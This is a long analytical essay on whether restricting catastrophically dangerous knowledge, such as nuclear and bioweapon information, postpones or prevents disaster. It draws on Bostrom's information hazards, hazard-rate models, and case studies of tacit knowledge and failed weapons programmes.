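# Restricting Access to Catastrophically Dangerous Knowledge: Postponing Disaster and Preventing It

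## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Some true information would help people cause a catastrophe. The design of a nuclear weapon is the oldest example, and a method for making a pathogen both lethal and highly contagious is now the usual one. Since 1945 scientists, governments and philosophers have disagreed about whether to keep such knowledge from most people, and how. One modest argument for restriction is that keeping dangerous knowledge from the wrong people for some years is worth the trouble, even though secrets leak and other people rediscover them. Critics reply that ignorance is seldom what stops a would-be attacker, that delaying a disaster doesn't prevent it, and that secrecy itself does harm.

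In *Some Information Is too Dangerous to Be on the Internet*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2006) contrasts the views of two physicists who worked on the American atomic bomb project. Edward Teller held that "there is no case where ignorance should be preferred to knowledge", and thought this especially true of terrible knowledge. According to Müller, Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, wanted to limit the spread of information about nuclear weapons as far as possible, even though nobody could undo the discovery. Müller sides with Oppenheimer.

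Neither Teller nor Oppenheimer fully matches the view Müller assigns him. Müller places both views just after the invention of the atomic bomb, but WIST (2021), an online collection of quotations, traces Teller's sentence to a 1994 interview about the debate over the hydrogen bomb. In another interview, which the National Security Archive has put online, Teller called for "knowledge, knowledge and more knowledge" but wanted it in the hands of people "a little less stupid than the rest of us", which is different from wanting everyone to have it. Müller gives no source for Oppenheimer's view. Oppenheimer's farewell speech at Los Alamos in November 1945, which the laboratory published as *Farewell, Los Alamos* (2023), partly contradicts that view, since he said that "secrecy strikes at the very root of what science is". He proposed an international atomic energy commission, compulsory exchanges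 of scientists and students, and a ban on making bombs. He thought nations should decide together how much to keep secret. The attributions are therefore shaky, but people still hold both positions.

### How true information does harm

The usual term for the problem, *information hazard*, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The research group Convergence Analysis stresses that the definition requires only a risk of harm, so a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe. The harm also need not fall on the person who learns the information. The term is so broad that Bostrom applies it even to film spoilers. *Dangerous knowledge* is the narrower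 category of true information that would help someone cause a catastrophe, whether by intent or by accident.

Bostrom distinguishes several ways information can be dangerous, three of which matter for restriction. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. A well-prepared physicist may need only the idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb, and every rival learns from a successful test that such a bomb can be built. An attention hazard can arise from material that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, most of them poor, and experts who publicly worry about one method shorten the search.

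*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical cases of attention hazards. When governments publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan concluded that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and later developed and used them in the Second World War. Decades later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme. Both cases rest on claims about motive, which are hard to prove, but the mechanism is plausible enough.

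A censor can deal with a data hazard by deleting the data, but this does little against an idea hazard. Deletion can also create an attention hazard, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the missing part is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

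### Spread, use and the select few

Most existing limits on information protect someone's rights, and Müller sorts them by whether they govern the information's spread or its use. Patents limit use, since anyone may read a patent but only the owner and those with permission may use the invention. Privacy limits spread, so a stranger who reads someone's diary has already wronged them, even without doing anything further. In both cases a particular person holds the right and can waive it, but no one holds such a right over dangerous information, so no one's consent would make it acceptable to publish.

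Müller therefore needs a different ground for restricting dangerous knowledge, and he argues that spreading it is wrong because using it would be wrong. Suppose that someone finds a way to kill all life on Earth at once. No purpose could justify using it. If there is also no independent reason to spread the information, spreading it is wrong too. The argument depends mostly on this second condition, and Müller concedes that he has no argument for a reader who values freedom of information above whatever using the information would destroy.

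Taken strictly, this reasoning would leave the knowledge with no one, but it also applies to almost no actual knowledge. Müller recognizes that even knowledge of bombs, poisons and software flaws has rare good uses. If poison had been the only way to remove Hitler, using it might have been a duty. Such knowledge is also constantly needed for defense, since doctors must treat poisonings and technicians must disarm bombs. He therefore proposes leaving it with a "select few", specialists who know as much as possible about the techniques but are under outside control in how they use them. He admits that computer security experts would make the most dangerous hackers. The arrangement concentrates the risk in people whom society can choose and watch, so it depends on how well society does both.

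Numbers matter so much because of what the security writer Bruce Schneier calls "technique propagation". In Müller's own example, a few specialists who know how to cheat coin-operated telephones cost the telephone company little, but a program that anyone can download to make free calls is a serious problem, because its users don't need to understand the trick. Müller would restrict techniques of this sort but not opinions. He would let al-Qaeda run a website to defend its views, and would object only if the site gave instructions for making bombs.

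### Forms of restriction

*Restriction* here means any measure that keeps knowledge from some people. The main forms, roughly from mildest to strictest, are these:

- Silence about implications. Researchers publish a result but refrain from pointing out how someone could misuse it.
- Redaction. Scientists who in 2013 reported what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin published their findings and, as Lewis and colleagues recount, withheld its genetic sequence.
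- Vetted access. The information exists in full, but only approved people may see it or work with it.
- Non-publication. Before the American bomb project began, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded some colleagues not to publish on aspects of nuclear fission.
- Classification by law. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), cites two American statutes. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets defence agencies block a patent and order the inventor to keep quiet, though it does not bind inventors who never apply for one. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons is "born secret": it counts as classified from the start, whoever produces it, until officials release it.
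- Not seeking the knowledge at all.

Bostrom treats the last measure, investing less in certain discoveries, as gentler than bans and censorship, since a scientist or funder can choose another project. But its effect is the strictest of any measure on the list, because the people who build defences also go without the knowledge.

Vetted access can be more or less strict. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five access levels for biological data that could give AI models dangerous capabilities. The vast majority of biological data would fall in the lowest level, which has no restrictions. The requirements get stricter with each level after that, from managed access with logs of who took what, to proof of identity, to approval of the particular use, to screening of users in advance. At the top two levels, researchers would send their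 programs to a secure facility that holds the data, and only checked results would leave. The scheme covers newly created data and would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak.

Bostrom lists control of materials and equipment separately from restrictions on knowledge. A government can guard enriched uranium and detect a theft by counting the stock, but this doesn't work for information, because copying a file removes nothing. Control of materials can also keep working long after the knowledge has become public. It fails when the ingredients are everywhere, as in Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, where anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Lewis and colleagues argue that biology is moving in this direction, with information overtaking physical samples as the main security concern while biosecurity practice still concentrates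 on the samples.

### The malevolent and the incompetent

Dangerous knowledge could lead to a catastrophe through malevolent people, who intend the harm, or incompetent people, who may mean well but cause it by accident or misjudgement. Biologists make the same distinction between biosecurity, which concerns deliberate misuse, and biosafety, which concerns accidents.

Malevolent people are the more familiar worry, and Bostrom gives a reason to expect that some will always exist. For almost any action, however self-defeating, a large enough population will include a few people who would choose it out of hatred, revenge, delusion or a wish to see what happens. He uses the term *apocalyptic residual* for the few who would destroy civilization even at great personal sacrifice. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons. How much damage such people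 do depends on the technology available to them. Bostrom imagines a weapon that five semi-skilled people could make in a year. If it were a small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it were a biological agent that could kill billions from a single release, one successful group could destroy civilization, and he would expect civilization to last only a few years.

The residual is part of a larger claim, Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis*, that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines this condition as one in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing grave crimes, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary as widely as they do now. Devastation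 means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but says nobody should be confident that it is false. The case for restriction needs only the weaker claim that the spread of some knowledge would make a catastrophe more likely.

Restriction would have to be thorough to do much good, judging by one of Bostrom's estimates. If a technology let ordinary individuals kill on a huge scale, he thinks halving the number of people in the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk of devastation by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one such person or many thousands. If that uncertainty is spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, halving the number moves it by about 0.3 of an order (the base-10 logarithm of 2), which is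 10 percent of a three-order range and 5 percent of a six-order range. The same calculation applies to a restriction that keeps the knowledge from half of the residual. A leaky restriction would therefore do little even if it lasted indefinitely, whereas a nearly complete one might do a good deal in a few years.

Cases of incompetence are better documented. According to *Biosecurity in an age of open science* (2022), the United States realised in 2015 that over a decade it had sent 575 shipments of live anthrax to eight countries, believing the anthrax was inactivated. In 2003 and 2004, incidents at three laboratories led to six infections with the first SARS virus. These were professional institutions, so vetting people for good intentions would not have helped. Restricting access guards against such accidents mainly by reducing the number of places where they can happen.

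Secrecy can also make accidents more likely. Lewis and colleagues point out that well-meaning people may stumble into a danger that others have kept secret. In 2001 the Australian government favoured publishing an alarming result about a mouse virus, largely because another group might do something similar without seeing the risk. Such a warning protects against incompetence, but it may also instruct people who want to do harm. Bostrom describes an extreme form of the problem, in which normally responsible people make the ordinary checks on a technology but devastate civilization because they do not know about a hidden flaw in it.

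### Postponement, prevention and the five premises

*Postponement* delays a catastrophe without changing the chance that it eventually happens. *Prevention* lowers the chance that it ever happens. If a restriction holds back a method of attack for ten years and the attack then happens as it otherwise would have, the restriction has postponed it. If a vaccine that would stop the attack becomes available in the ninth year, the restriction has prevented it. Whether a delay postpones or prevents a catastrophe depends on what else happens in the meantime.

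The argument for restriction can now be set out in five premises:

1. Lack of knowledge is part of what holds people back from causing a catastrophe.
2. Some of the people who would gain the knowledge are malevolent or incompetent.
3. Restriction keeps it from them for a time.
4. That time is worth having.
5. Its worth exceeds the cost of restriction.

If all five hold for a piece of knowledge, people ought to restrict it. The first three establish that restriction causes a delay, and the last two that the delay is worth the drawbacks. Since each can hold for one piece of knowledge and fail for another, the argument supports restriction case by case, not secrecy in general.

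Müller himself raises an objection to the first premise. He writes that nuclear weapons have spread little because equipment and raw materials are hard to get, not because information is lacking. Tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and cannot get from written instructions, may be a further barrier. The premise is only that ignorance is part of the obstacle, and how large a part varies by field. Lewis and colleagues note that even with perfect knowledge, only something like a large state can build a nuclear weapon, while one person can exploit a flaw in a bank's software.

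Hardly anyone denies the second premise outright, but there is disagreement about how many such people exist and whether they could carry out their plans. Müller remarks that most groups that their opponents call terrorists do not try to cause the greatest possible damage, partly because they care about their public image.

Leaks and independent rediscovery count against premise 3. Because of them, Bostrom calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure". How much they weaken the premise depends on the adversary. Lewis and colleagues reason that hiding an easy discovery from a few highly sophisticated attackers achieves little, because they will probably find it themselves. But even an easy discovery is worth hiding from a large number of unsophisticated attackers, because many of them would never make it.

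Someone who accepts all of this may still object to premise 4 by asking what anyone gains from delay if the catastrophe comes in the end. One reply is that the extra years are good in themselves for the people who live through them. Another is that the delay may end up preventing the catastrophe.

The drawbacks of secrecy bear on premise 5, and the botulinum case shows one of them. By withholding the sequence, the discoverers limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment and delayed the discovery that the danger was smaller than it looked. When other laboratories obtained strains of the bacterium, they found that the toxin was less novel than the first reports had suggested and that an existing antitoxin worked against it. Secrecy can also do political harm. Bostrom warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and he quotes the physicist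 Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that for many insiders access to classified information is the chief source of their power.

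## When a delay lowers the chance that catastrophe ever comes

A restriction that delays a catastrophe by centuries might still leave it certain to happen, while one that lasts only ten years might lower the chance that it ever happens. Whether a delay lowers that chance depends on how many people could cause the catastrophe, how likely each of them is to do it, and how soon protection arrives. Nobody knows these quantities well, so worked figures are only illustrative, but they show what has to be true for a delay to prevent a catastrophe rather than just postpone it.

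### A danger that never ends

John Sotos (2019), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, built a simple model to estimate how long a technological civilization lasts once many of its members can destroy it. Suppose that E people are able to end civilization and that each has the same chance P of doing so in any one year. Civilization survives the year only if all of them refrain, and the chance of that is (1 − P) multiplied by itself E times. The chance of surviving for y years is therefore

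(1 − P)^(Ey).

When P is small, this is very nearly e^(−EPy). The product EP is the *hazard rate*, the chance per year that the catastrophe happens if it has not happened already. The chance of survival falls to one half when EPy reaches the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.7, so the median survival time is about 0.7/(EP) years.

If P is 1 in 100,000 and 1,000 people have the ability, the hazard rate is 1 percent a year and the median survival time is about 69 years. If a restriction leaves only 100 people with the ability, the median rises to about 690 years. But the chance of surviving forever is zero in both cases, because the chance of survival halves with each median period that passes. Sotos calculates that about one civilization in 10^24 would remain after 80 such periods. In this model, any restriction that leaves even one person able to act only postpones the catastrophe.

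Sotos offers the result as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of other civilizations. The mathematician Joshua Cooper had proposed a similar answer in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013). He argued that any species that reaches the space age will almost immediately work out its own genetic chemistry, and that some individual will then design a pathogen that kills everyone. In Sotos's terms, Cooper expects EP to become large soon after a civilization builds rockets. The lack of visible aliens is weak evidence for either model because it has many other possible explanations.

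To estimate E, Sotos used the authors listed in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. His median survival time was decades to centuries, even with values of P he considered optimistic. Authorship is a rough proxy, because contributing to a paper doesn't show that someone could end civilization. The biologist Kevin Esvelt (2022), in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, estimated more directly that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates had the skill to assemble a virus from published instructions. He added that they could not yet start a pandemic this way, because nobody had credibly identified a virus likely to cause one.

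If E were 30,000, the median would be 23 years with P at one in a million, 230 years at one in ten million and 2,300 years at one in a hundred million. We can't tell which of these is right by counting scientists, because P depends on how many of them would want to cause such a catastrophe. None has happened, so we have no record from which to estimate P.

### Growing numbers of capable people

In their unfinished draft *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, Shovelain and Turchin (2018) object that Sotos holds E constant. As equipment gets cheaper and methods get easier, more people can use a dangerous technology. According to Esvelt, other laboratories typically reproduce a leading biotechnology laboratory's advance after one year, undergraduates can do so after five, and high school students after 12 or 13.

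If E grows exponentially, so does the hazard rate, and the danger arrives quite suddenly. In one of Shovelain and Turchin's illustrations, the chance that the catastrophe has happened climbs from about 1 percent to almost 99 percent within ten years, a period they call a "dangerous decade".

A restriction also delays catastrophe by much less when E is growing, because cutting E tenfold adds only about as much time as E takes to grow tenfold, a little over three doublings. With 1,000 people and a P of 1 in 100,000 as before, but with E doubling every two years, the median survival time is about 9 years instead of 69. If the restriction leaves only 100 people with the ability at the start, the median is about 16 years. The restriction therefore adds between six and seven years, compared with more than 600 when E is constant. Shovelain and Turchin report a shift of only about five years for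 a tenfold cut in P, partly because the numbers in the curve they plot double every 1.4 years, not every two as they state.

Their two-year doubling time comes from Moore's law, under which computer chips double in capacity about every two years, and from similar trends in biotechnology. The number of skilled people probably grows more slowly than equipment prices fall, since training takes years. With a doubling time of 20 years, the tenfold cut would delay the catastrophe by about 58 years. The length of the delay therefore depends heavily on how fast the ability is spreading anyway. However slowly E grows, though, the probability of eventual survival is still zero.

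### Adding protection

Neither model allows the danger to end. Bostrom describes a vulnerability as opening when someone discovers an easy way to cause mass destruction, and usually closing when protective technology can keep the damage to an acceptable level at a reasonable cost. If no protection is possible, the world stays vulnerable unless it loses the dangerous technology, and Sotos's conclusion holds.

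To include protection, let h be the hazard rate and d the *protection rate*, the chance per year that an adequate defence arrives given that none has arrived yet. Assume that both are constant and that a defence, once it arrives, ends the danger for good. The chance that neither event has happened by year t is e^(−(h+d)t). Multiplying this by h and adding up over all future time gives the chance that the catastrophe comes first:

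h/(h + d).

With h at 1 percent a year and d at 2 percent, the catastrophe comes first 33 percent of the time. A restriction that cuts h tenfold, to 0.1 percent, lowers that to about 5 percent. The restriction therefore prevents most of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, whereas in Sotos's model it had no effect on the eventual outcome.

The chance that catastrophe ever comes depends only on the ratio of the hazard rate h to the protection rate d. Making protection arrive ten times as fast therefore lowers the risk as much as cutting the hazard rate tenfold. A restriction doesn't lower the risk if it slows protection and catastrophe by the same factor. If secrecy halves the hazard rate but also halves the protection rate, because defenders can't get the information they need, the chance of catastrophe stays at 33 percent.

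Restriction also lowers the chance of catastrophe less when h is much larger than d. If the hazard rate is 50 percent a year and the protection rate is 2 percent, the catastrophe comes first 96 percent of the time. Cutting the hazard rate tenfold lowers that chance only to 71 percent.

These tenfold cuts have to last until a defence arrives, which takes 50 years on average when d is 2 percent. Few restrictions are likely to hold for that long. Suppose a restriction works perfectly for ten years and then fails completely. If work on a defence continues during those years, there is an 18 percent chance that one arrives before the knowledge gets out. In the other 82 percent of cases, the world faces the original risk of one in three, so the overall chance of catastrophe is about 27 percent. If work on a defence starts only when the knowledge gets out, the chance is still 33 percent, and the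 restriction has only delayed any catastrophe. If work continues during the restriction but secrecy halves its speed, the chance is about 30 percent.

In general, a complete delay of L years multiplies the risk by e^(−dL), where d is the protection rate during the delay. The same ten years can therefore be worth a lot or almost nothing. With the hazard rate at 1 percent a year, the chances of catastrophe are:

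| Protection rate per year | No restriction | Complete restriction for ten years, with work on protection continuing | Hazard cut tenfold until protection arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 83% | 82% | 33% |
| 2% | 33% | 27% | 5% |
| 10% | 9% | 3% | 1% |

A ten-year delay hardly lowers the risk when a defence is on average 500 years away, as in the top row, but it removes almost two thirds of the risk when a defence is on average ten years away.

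On these assumptions, a temporary restriction doesn't have to be complete to be useful. With d at 2 percent, the overall chance of catastrophe is 28 percent if the restriction cuts the hazard by 90 percent for ten years, compared with 27 percent if it removes the hazard entirely for that time. Ending a complete restriction a year early would raise the chance by about as much. These figures apply to a restriction that stops 90 percent of people only if it also removes 90 percent of the hazard.

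The constant protection rate is also unrealistic, because research accumulates. Ten years of work might produce no finished defence but still greatly shorten the remaining wait for one. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models safety knowledge in AI development as a stock that lowers the hazard of every later system. His numerical scenario uses judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that has published proposals for pacing AI development. In it, safety research has to cut the hazard of the final system about 57-fold to keep the monthly risk under a ceiling. That means halving the hazard almost six times, and each halving takes about three months even if the developer puts all its computing power into safety research.

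In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe depends heavily on how the developer uses the extra time. If it concentrates on safety and then resumes development on the original path, the chance can be as low as 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. If it pauses and uses all its computing power to serve customers, it learns nothing about safety, and the systems already in use remain a danger throughout the pause. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If the research is unproductive, keeping to the same ceiling could require years of delay.

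### Slowing everything, or only the danger

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) presents an economic model with a more general condition for long-run survival. If H is the sum of the hazard rate over all future years, the chance that the catastrophe never comes is e^(−H), so survival is possible only if H is finite. A hazard that stays at 1 percent a year adds up to infinity, but one that starts at 1 percent and halves every ten years adds up to about 0.14, which gives a 13 percent chance that the catastrophe ever happens.

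Suppose a restriction delays this second danger by ten years. If safety keeps improving during the delay, the hazard will start at only 0.5 percent a year, and the chance of catastrophe drops to 7 percent. If safety starts to improve only when the danger begins, the hazards are the same as before but arrive ten years later, and the chance is still 13 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same point about a series of dangerous experiments. If each carries a fixed risk, changing their dates does not change the chance that one goes wrong.

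In one of their examples, slowing the dangerous technology alone can make survival possible where it would otherwise be impossible. The hazard is the product of a danger that grows with technology and a safety factor that shrinks with the inverse square of time, however fast technology moves. If the danger grows slightly more slowly than in proportion to time, H is finite and civilization may survive, but if it grows slightly faster than in proportion, H is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

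But Trammell and Aschenbrenner mainly argue for going faster. If the hazard depends only on the overall level of technology, civilization has to pass through the dangerous levels to reach safer ones, and slower progress means more years spent at each. Stopping would be the worst choice, because the present hazard would continue forever. They imagine returning the world to its state in 1924, which might be safer at first but would largely mean living through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. In a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

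This is a good argument against slowing research in general, but it has little force against restricting a particular piece of dangerous knowledge, because it applies only when everything that affects the hazard speeds up or slows down together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies that help people engineer pathogens may lower the risk of pandemics more than changing the pace of all research. Their argument becomes relevant when a restriction is so broad that it also slows the people who develop the vaccines.

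### Whether risk falls in proportion to access

In Sotos's model, everyone with the knowledge is equally dangerous, so keeping it from nine people in ten cuts the hazard tenfold. Real people differ in how likely they are to misuse it. Suppose 1,000 people have access, 990 of them would never misuse it, and each of the other ten has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in any year. The hazard rate is 1 percent a year, as before. Removing 900 people at random leaves, on average, one dangerous person and a hazard of 0.1 percent. But if all ten dangerous people are determined enough to get around the restriction, it may exclude 900 harmless people and leave the hazard at 1 percent. Vetting that catches nine of the ten would cut the hazard to 0.1 percent while excluding almost nobody.

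Biosecurity researchers disagree about who the dangerous people are. Sandberg and Nelson (2020) argued that disgruntled students and amateur biologists each pose a very small threat but together account for most of the danger of misuse. Michael Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, replies that one stage in developing a new agent capable of global catastrophe is vastly harder than the others, and that only a well-resourced group intending harm could complete it. E would then be a handful of large programmes, and restricting thousands of ordinary researchers would barely affect the hazard. Montague would rather see governments use intelligence gathering to find the programmes. His argument is weaker where legitimate scientists have already done the hard part. Esvelt fears that this will happen if they identify natural viruses capable of causing a pandemic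 and publish their findings.

Bostrom's estimate of 5 or 10 percent for halving the apocalyptic residual departs from proportionality for another reason. Sotos assumes that one person is enough to end civilization, whereas Bostrom does not fix the number of people needed. If a technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, he treats death tolls of a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion and everyone as roughly equally likely. His threshold for devastation is about 1.2 billion deaths at today's population, so reaching it would take about 1,200, 120, 12, two and one attackers, respectively.

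Suppose that 300 people have both the means and the will to act, and all of them do. They are enough to cause a catastrophe in every case except the first. A policy that halves their number to 150 changes nothing, because 150 is still above the threshold of 120. A cut from 200 to 100 would cross that threshold. Since most of the thresholds are about a factor of ten apart, halving the number of attackers crosses one only about 30 percent of the time. Each crossing removes one of the five equally likely cases, so halving lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 6 percentage points on average.

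Halving the number of people willing to devastate civilization doubles the expected wait before one of them succeeds, and a defence may arrive during that wait. Bostrom writes that if a single person could devastate civilization, shrinking this group would do nothing to forestall it unless the number fell to zero. That is right if the people who remain have unlimited time and will sooner or later act.

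Bostrom's estimate is about people with the motive, while a restriction reduces the number of people with the knowledge. His reasoning still applies, because only people with both matter, and keeping the knowledge from a random half of the population halves their number. How much this helps depends on how many such people there were to begin with. Let m be the number of people expected to have the knowledge and use it over the whole dangerous period, and assume that one is enough to cause a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − e^(−m). Halving m from 10 to 5 lowers this chance only from 99.995 percent to 99.3 percent, while halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers the chance from 9.5 percent to 4.9 percent, almost in proportion.

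Bostrom's pessimism therefore fits methods that almost anyone could use. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is in the residual and would not be deterred by any threat of punishment. At that rate, the world contains at least 8,000 such people, and halving access would still leave thousands of them able to use the method. But if only 30,000 specialists could use it, the chance that they include even one such person would be only about 3 percent at one in a million, and halving the group would roughly halve that chance. The real chance could be higher, because people who want to cause a catastrophe may train as specialists or recruit them. For example, a member who had trained as a virologist started Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme.

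Bostrom himself makes an exception for techniques that only specialists can use. A dangerous technique may at first be so difficult that, for several years, only experts in a particular type of laboratory can use it. He thinks stricter screening of applicants to those laboratories could meaningfully lower the risk during this period, and would give others time to prepare more lasting protection before the technique becomes easy enough for everyone else.

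## Whether lack of knowledge is what holds people back

The calculations about delay treated anyone who has dangerous knowledge as able to use it. Many critics of restriction think hardly anyone is. An attacker also needs materials, practical skill, a working organization and a reason to kill on a huge scale. People who lack even one of these are harmless with or without the information, so withholding it from them does not change the hazard rate.

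This doesn't by itself make information unimportant. If an attack requires several things, the chance of success is roughly the product of the chances of getting each one. Halving the share of would-be attackers who have the information then halves the risk, even if materials are much harder to get. The objection is stronger when the groups with the skill and materials tend to be the ones that could work out the information themselves. Suppose 100 groups want to cause a catastrophe, ten of them have the skill and materials, and nine of those ten could work out the information. Keeping it perfectly secret would then stop only one capable group, because the other 90 would have failed even with the information.

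Premise 1 therefore needs people who have everything except the knowledge and can't easily find it out.

### What a bomb design leaves out

Tacit knowledge is what people learn by practice, unlike explicit knowledge, which they can put into words or symbols and so can copy and send. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995), in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, give riding a bicycle as an everyday example. They argue that designing and building nuclear weapons also depends on tacit knowledge, so if every country stopped doing it for long enough, later generations would have to reinvent the weapons.

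Some of their evidence comes from the wartime Los Alamos laboratory, which started with most of the relevant physics already known. As MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines*, Oppenheimer wrote in 1942 that three experienced physicists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the design. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years after the laboratory opened, it had a technical staff of about 3,000, largely because practical jobs that the physicists had thought simple turned out to be hard.

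MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at countries that tried to copy the American bomb. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of it. With Stalin's full backing, Soviet designers took four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although some of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of tacit knowledge, since both countries also had to build an industry to make the nuclear material.

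The US government's second weapons laboratory, set up at Livermore in 1952, comes closer to isolating the effect of lacking tacit knowledge. Michael Aaron Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, describes how its designers could read everything Los Alamos had written and had enough money and material, but their first two tests still failed, partly because they had chosen unfamiliar designs. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme fail more often, cost more and take longer, but probably won't stop it. If so, it mostly delays a programme, as secrecy does.

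Livermore later tested how much of an obstacle the explicit part is. In the Nth Country Experiment, which began in 1964, it asked physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon from public sources alone. Three took part, usually two at a time, and they finished in about three years. According to the National Security Archive, one of them recalled a veteran designer saying afterwards that their bomb would have exploded with a force on the order of the one dropped on Hiroshima. According to the Nuclear Museum, two of the laboratory's own experts disagreed with some of the calculations, but government censors have blacked out so much of their critique that outsiders can't judge how serious the errors were.

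The result supports the objection, because secrecy did not keep the design from people able to use it. Supervisors communicated with the participants only in writing, to avoid giving anything away through their expressions. But the laboratory placed the participants in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and they could draw on a large open literature. They also knew that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists had not known. Needing three years of work from physicists of this quality would delay a government modestly, but it could stop a small group completely.

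The experiment produced only a paper design. The physicists estimated in their report that a plant to make the nuclear material would cost about $60 million in 1960s money, plus about $10 million a year to run, and would need several hundred staff. That fits Müller's view that the difficulty of getting materials has done more than secrecy to keep nuclear weapons rare. The National Security Archive agrees that access to the material is still the main barrier, but finds it hard to fault the government for protecting design information as well. That information would matter most if someone stole or bought the material.

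### Biological weapons and Aum Shinrikyo

Biological weapons have no such bottleneck, since their ingredients are cheap and can reproduce, so they are where one might most expect information to be the main obstacle. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, studied past weapons programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, and found that collecting the right information and experts did not guarantee a working weapon. In a 2014 book of the same title, based partly on interviews with people who had worked in those programmes, she concludes that the programmes rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, however much money they spent. Specialists have to share what they know and fit their work together. This is hardest in covert programmes, because members who hide from the police also have to hide from people who could help them. She sees the same problems in South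 Africa's programme and Aum Shinrikyo's.

Aum is the obvious test of whether money and training are enough, because the sect was rich, had recruited university-trained scientists and wanted mass death. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights Into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2011), describe its biological programme as a failure. Between 1990 and 1995 the sect repeatedly tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax around Tokyo, and as far as anyone knows it made nobody ill. Its chemists did better, producing the nerve agent sarin, with which Aum killed about 20 people and injured thousands in two attacks in 1994 and 1995.

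Aum may have failed for lack of information as much as lack of skill, though critics of restriction often cite it as proof that skill matters more. The anthrax that the sect released in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain, and with better advice it might have failed later or not at all. Danzig and colleagues compare living with groups like Aum to Russian roulette, in which most of the chambers are empty.

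Montague makes the most sweeping version of the objection, arguing that only a well-funded group could develop a catastrophic new agent. He thinks the hardest stage by far is finding out whether a new agent would spread in the outside world. That depends mostly on people, animals and surroundings that no laboratory can reproduce, so he thinks neither better biotechnology nor AI makes this stage much easier. For the same reason, he thinks nobody will produce such an agent by accident. He worries less about known diseases, because doctors would recognize them and already have some idea how to respond. But recognizing a disease helps only if there are enough vaccines and treatments and they reach people in time.

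Alisa Carrigan argued in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* for keeping nuclear expertise from scientists in potentially dangerous countries. The physicist Ahmad Shariati replied in *Constraining potential bomb builders* (2008) that a country with enough motivation will probably get the knowledge anyway, and that it would be better to address the motivation. His example is South Africa, which built nuclear weapons while in conflict with its neighbours and its own people, and destroyed them when the conflict eased. His advice is good for dealing with governments, but it offers little against the apocalyptic residual, whose members have no grievance that a settlement could remove.

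### How the barriers get lower

Tacit knowledge doesn't stay tacit. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a now-routine method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built that skill into a machine, and today a user only needs to learn to use the machine. Shariati adds that a trick of the trade becomes explicit knowledge once somebody publishes it.

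Much laboratory skill may also be easier to acquire than the history of weapons programmes suggests. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), of the biosecurity organization SecureBio, object that the term covers abilities that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a written procedure reliably in weeks to months. Diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They believe that the simplest forms of misuse need only the basic skills. As evidence that beginners can acquire these, they cite the 7,500 students, some still at high school, who enter an annual competition to engineer organisms.

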